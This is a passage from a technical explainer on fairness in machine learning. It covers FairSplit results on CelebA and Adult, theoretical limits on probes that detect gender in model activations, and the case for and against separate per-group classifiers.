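If b_j, averaged over recent batches of training data, is above one half, the coordinate goes into the Fair Space. For instance, a coordinate that separates smiling from unsmiling faces but not men from women has a small V_class and a large V_gender. Training also penalizes statistical dependence between the Fair Space and gender, and rewards dependence between the Sensitive Space and gender so that the network can put gender information there.

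The target on CelebA was whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. The target on Adult, a set of census records, was whether a person earned more than $50,000. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and higher is better. The gaps are in percentage points. DRAlign is an earlier fairness method.

| Data and method | Average precision | Gap in shares assigned | Gap in true-positive rates |
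|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary training | 84.5% | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| CelebA, FairSplit | 80.4% | 18.3 | 2.6 |
| Adult, ordinary training | 76.7% | 19.4 | 9.3 |
| Adult, DRAlign | 73.6% | 0.7 | 34.2 |
| Adult, FairSplit | 72.9% | 1.0 | 8.2 |

DRAlign behaves like erasure in the surgeon example, almost achieving demographic parity but making the true-positive rates much less equal. On Adult, FairSplit has small gaps on both measures, but the classifier probably finds few high earners of either gender at the threshold used. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult earn more than $50,000, and FairSplit's false-positive rates for the two groups differ by only about 0.1 percentage points. The formula for the share assigned then implies that the other two gaps can be this small only if the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most about 18 percentage points for women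 and 10 for men. Shkabrii and colleagues report that the classifier's scores cluster in a narrow range below the threshold used, and that the gap in shares assigned is 19.8 points at the least favourable threshold.

The CelebA result is more convincing. The groups' base rates differ by 40 points and their error rates are nearly equal, so the remaining parity gap of 18.3 points implies that TPR exceeds FPR by about 46 points. The classifier is still useful, and its parity gap is about what equalised odds would produce.

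Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The share of a group that a classifier labels positive can differ from the group's base rate by at most the classifier's error rate in that group. The two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the difference in shares labeled positive. On CelebA, this minimum is 40.0 − 18.3 = 21.7 percentage points. In a controlled test with resampled photographs, the loss in average precision from using FairSplit rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points as the difference in base rates grew from 5 to 45 points.

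A more flexible classifier can still recover gender from the Fair Space. For four tasks on features from a frozen image network, linear probes on the Fair Space predicted gender with 50% to 64% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Small neural networks reached 89% to 97%. In the CelebA model from the table, even a linear probe reached 88.2%, more than the 85.7% on the activations of an ordinarily trained network. The fairness gaps are small because the final classifier uses only a few directions in the Fair Space, and these reveal little about gender. A new classifier trained on the same space for another purpose could use the other directions.

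### When a bias probe finds nothing

Failing to detect gender in scrubbed or erased activations doesn't show that it is absent. A theory by Hai and Li explains how a probe can miss it. They assume that a fraction m of texts contains a gender marker, such as "she" or "his wife", and that the rest carry no information about gender. Let s be the distance between the two means of the marked texts, in standard deviations along the best direction. No classifier can then have an AUROC above

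m²·Φ(s/√2) + 2m(1 − m)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − m)²/2

The three terms correspond to pairs of a woman's and a man's text in which both, one or neither has a marker. When neither has a marker, a probe can only rank the two texts at random. For large s the limit is 0.5 + m(2 − m)/2, which is 0.755 when 30% of texts have a marker. Probes trained on 300 such texts reached 0.67 to 0.73 in six language models for gender, race, religion and age. When every text had a marker, all the probes reached 1.000, so the usual tests with matched sentences can't distinguish a strong encoding from a very strong one.

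Hai and Li's formulas can also be used to calculate how many texts an audit needs. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the attribute, the formulas imply about 32 balanced test texts if 30% have a marker, but about 870 if only 5% do. This assumes a large s and the best possible direction, so a trained probe would need more. With a smaller sample, Hai and Li recommend reporting the audit as "underpowered" instead of calling the model unbiased. Sample size isn't a problem for Naowarat and colleagues, because the *Bias in Bios* test set contains 99,335 biographies.

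Under these assumptions, a nonlinear probe doesn't help, because the limit applies to every classifier. In 72 comparisons on real activations, the median AUROC was 0.068 lower for a kernel classifier than for a linear probe, and 0.015 lower for a small neural network.

The assumption that unmarked texts contain no information about gender often fails for occupations. Hai and Li trained gender probes on sentences with explicit markers, then applied them to sentences such as "This person is a nurse". The probes' scores separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87. The gender direction therefore partly overlaps with occupation, which makes gender hard to remove without affecting the predictions. New probes trained on the unmarked sentences reached an AUROC of 1.000, but they may have memorised the occupations, since there were only 16 and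 the same ones could appear in the training and test data in different sentences.

### A separate direction for each group

So far, we have used one occupation direction for both genders, but women and men may describe the same work differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn profiles in which women expressed their accomplishments more modestly than men. Words such as "award-winning" could then be stronger evidence of an occupation in men's biographies than in women's. Training a probe on each gender's biographies and testing it on the other's would show how much this difference affects the probes.

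If the directions differ between groups, a shared direction loses accuracy, as in the two-environment example at the start. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) proposes training a separate classifier for each group when using the sensitive attribute is ethical and legal. The method works with any learning algorithm and uses data from other groups when one group is small.

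Separate classifiers don't by themselves make error rates equal. In the surgeon example, the most accurate classifier for women still finds only 46% of female surgeons, because surgeons are rare among women. Lowering its threshold to the men's level raises this to 84%, but reduces accuracy for women from 93% to 84%. Dwork and colleagues therefore require the designer to specify a joint loss that sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They show how to minimise this loss efficiently if it is monotonic, which roughly means that reducing one group's errors, with everything else fixed, never increases the loss.

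*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) argues for a single classifier, trained to improve the results of the group for which it does worst. Such a classifier doesn't need to know anyone's group when in use, and the groups can learn from each other's data. If the group is known, one can add it to the inputs, and a sufficiently flexible classifier can then treat each group differently where that helps. A linear probe isn't flexible enough for this. Adding gender as an input a, equal to +1 or −1, only moves its threshold. To change the direction as well, the probe also needs the products of a with the activations:

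score = w_0·h + a·(d·h) + c·a + b

One gender then has the direction w_0 + d and the other has w_0 − d, which is the same split into a shared direction and corrections as before. Penalizing d gives partial pooling.

Using someone's group is easier to justify if it benefits that group. Ustun, Liu and Parkes proposed two conditions for this in 2019. Each group should do at least as well with its own classifier as with one that ignores group membership, and it should have no reason to prefer the classifier of another group. If R_g(w) is the error rate of direction w in group g, the conditions are

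R_g(w_g) ≤ R_g(w_pooled) and R_g(w_g) ≤ R_g(w_k) for every other group k

With unlimited data, choosing the w_g with the lowest error in each group would satisfy both. With little data, sampling noise can prevent this, and *Minimax Pareto Fairness* cites earlier work that warns against separate classifiers for this reason. If one in ten rappers in *Bias in Bios* were a woman, there would be about 90 female rappers to train on and 35 to test on. If the true-positive rate were 80%, its estimate from those 35 would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points.

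Checking the conditions is difficult for the same reason. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10% of a group's members and we compare them on 100 people. The measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so we couldn't reliably tell a 2-point improvement from a 2-point loss. Partial pooling is therefore safer for small groups.

One objection to separate classifiers, even when they work well, is that two people with identical biographies could get different results only because one is a woman. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores by sex on employment tests. Defenders of separate classifiers can reply that leaving out gender doesn't produce equal treatment either, since a probe can infer it from the rest of the text and use it even if nobody intended it to. This is a good argument against assuming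 that a gender-blind classifier is fair, but it doesn't show that explicit group rules are acceptable in hiring. Such rules are easier to defend in medicine, where the same measurement can indicate different risks in women and men.

A guarantee for a group also doesn't protect every member. A woman whose biography resembles most men's might do better with the men's classifier, even if women on average do better with the women's. Measuring the relevant trait directly, such as how modestly someone writes, would avoid using gender as a proxy and would also help people who are neither men nor women.

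Separate directions also require people to disclose their group, or the system to guess it. In the two-environment example, separate directions lost their advantage once the guess was wrong for more than about 16% of people. FairSplit and group DRO need the attribute only during training, which is less intrusive, though errors in it still matter. With 30% of the gender labels missing, FairSplit's gap in shares assigned on CelebA rose from 18.3 to 28.0 points, and with 30% of the labels wrong, its improvement over ordinary training disappeared. A system with separate directions could make disclosure optional and use the shared direction for anyone who declines, if the shared direction works reasonably well for every group.
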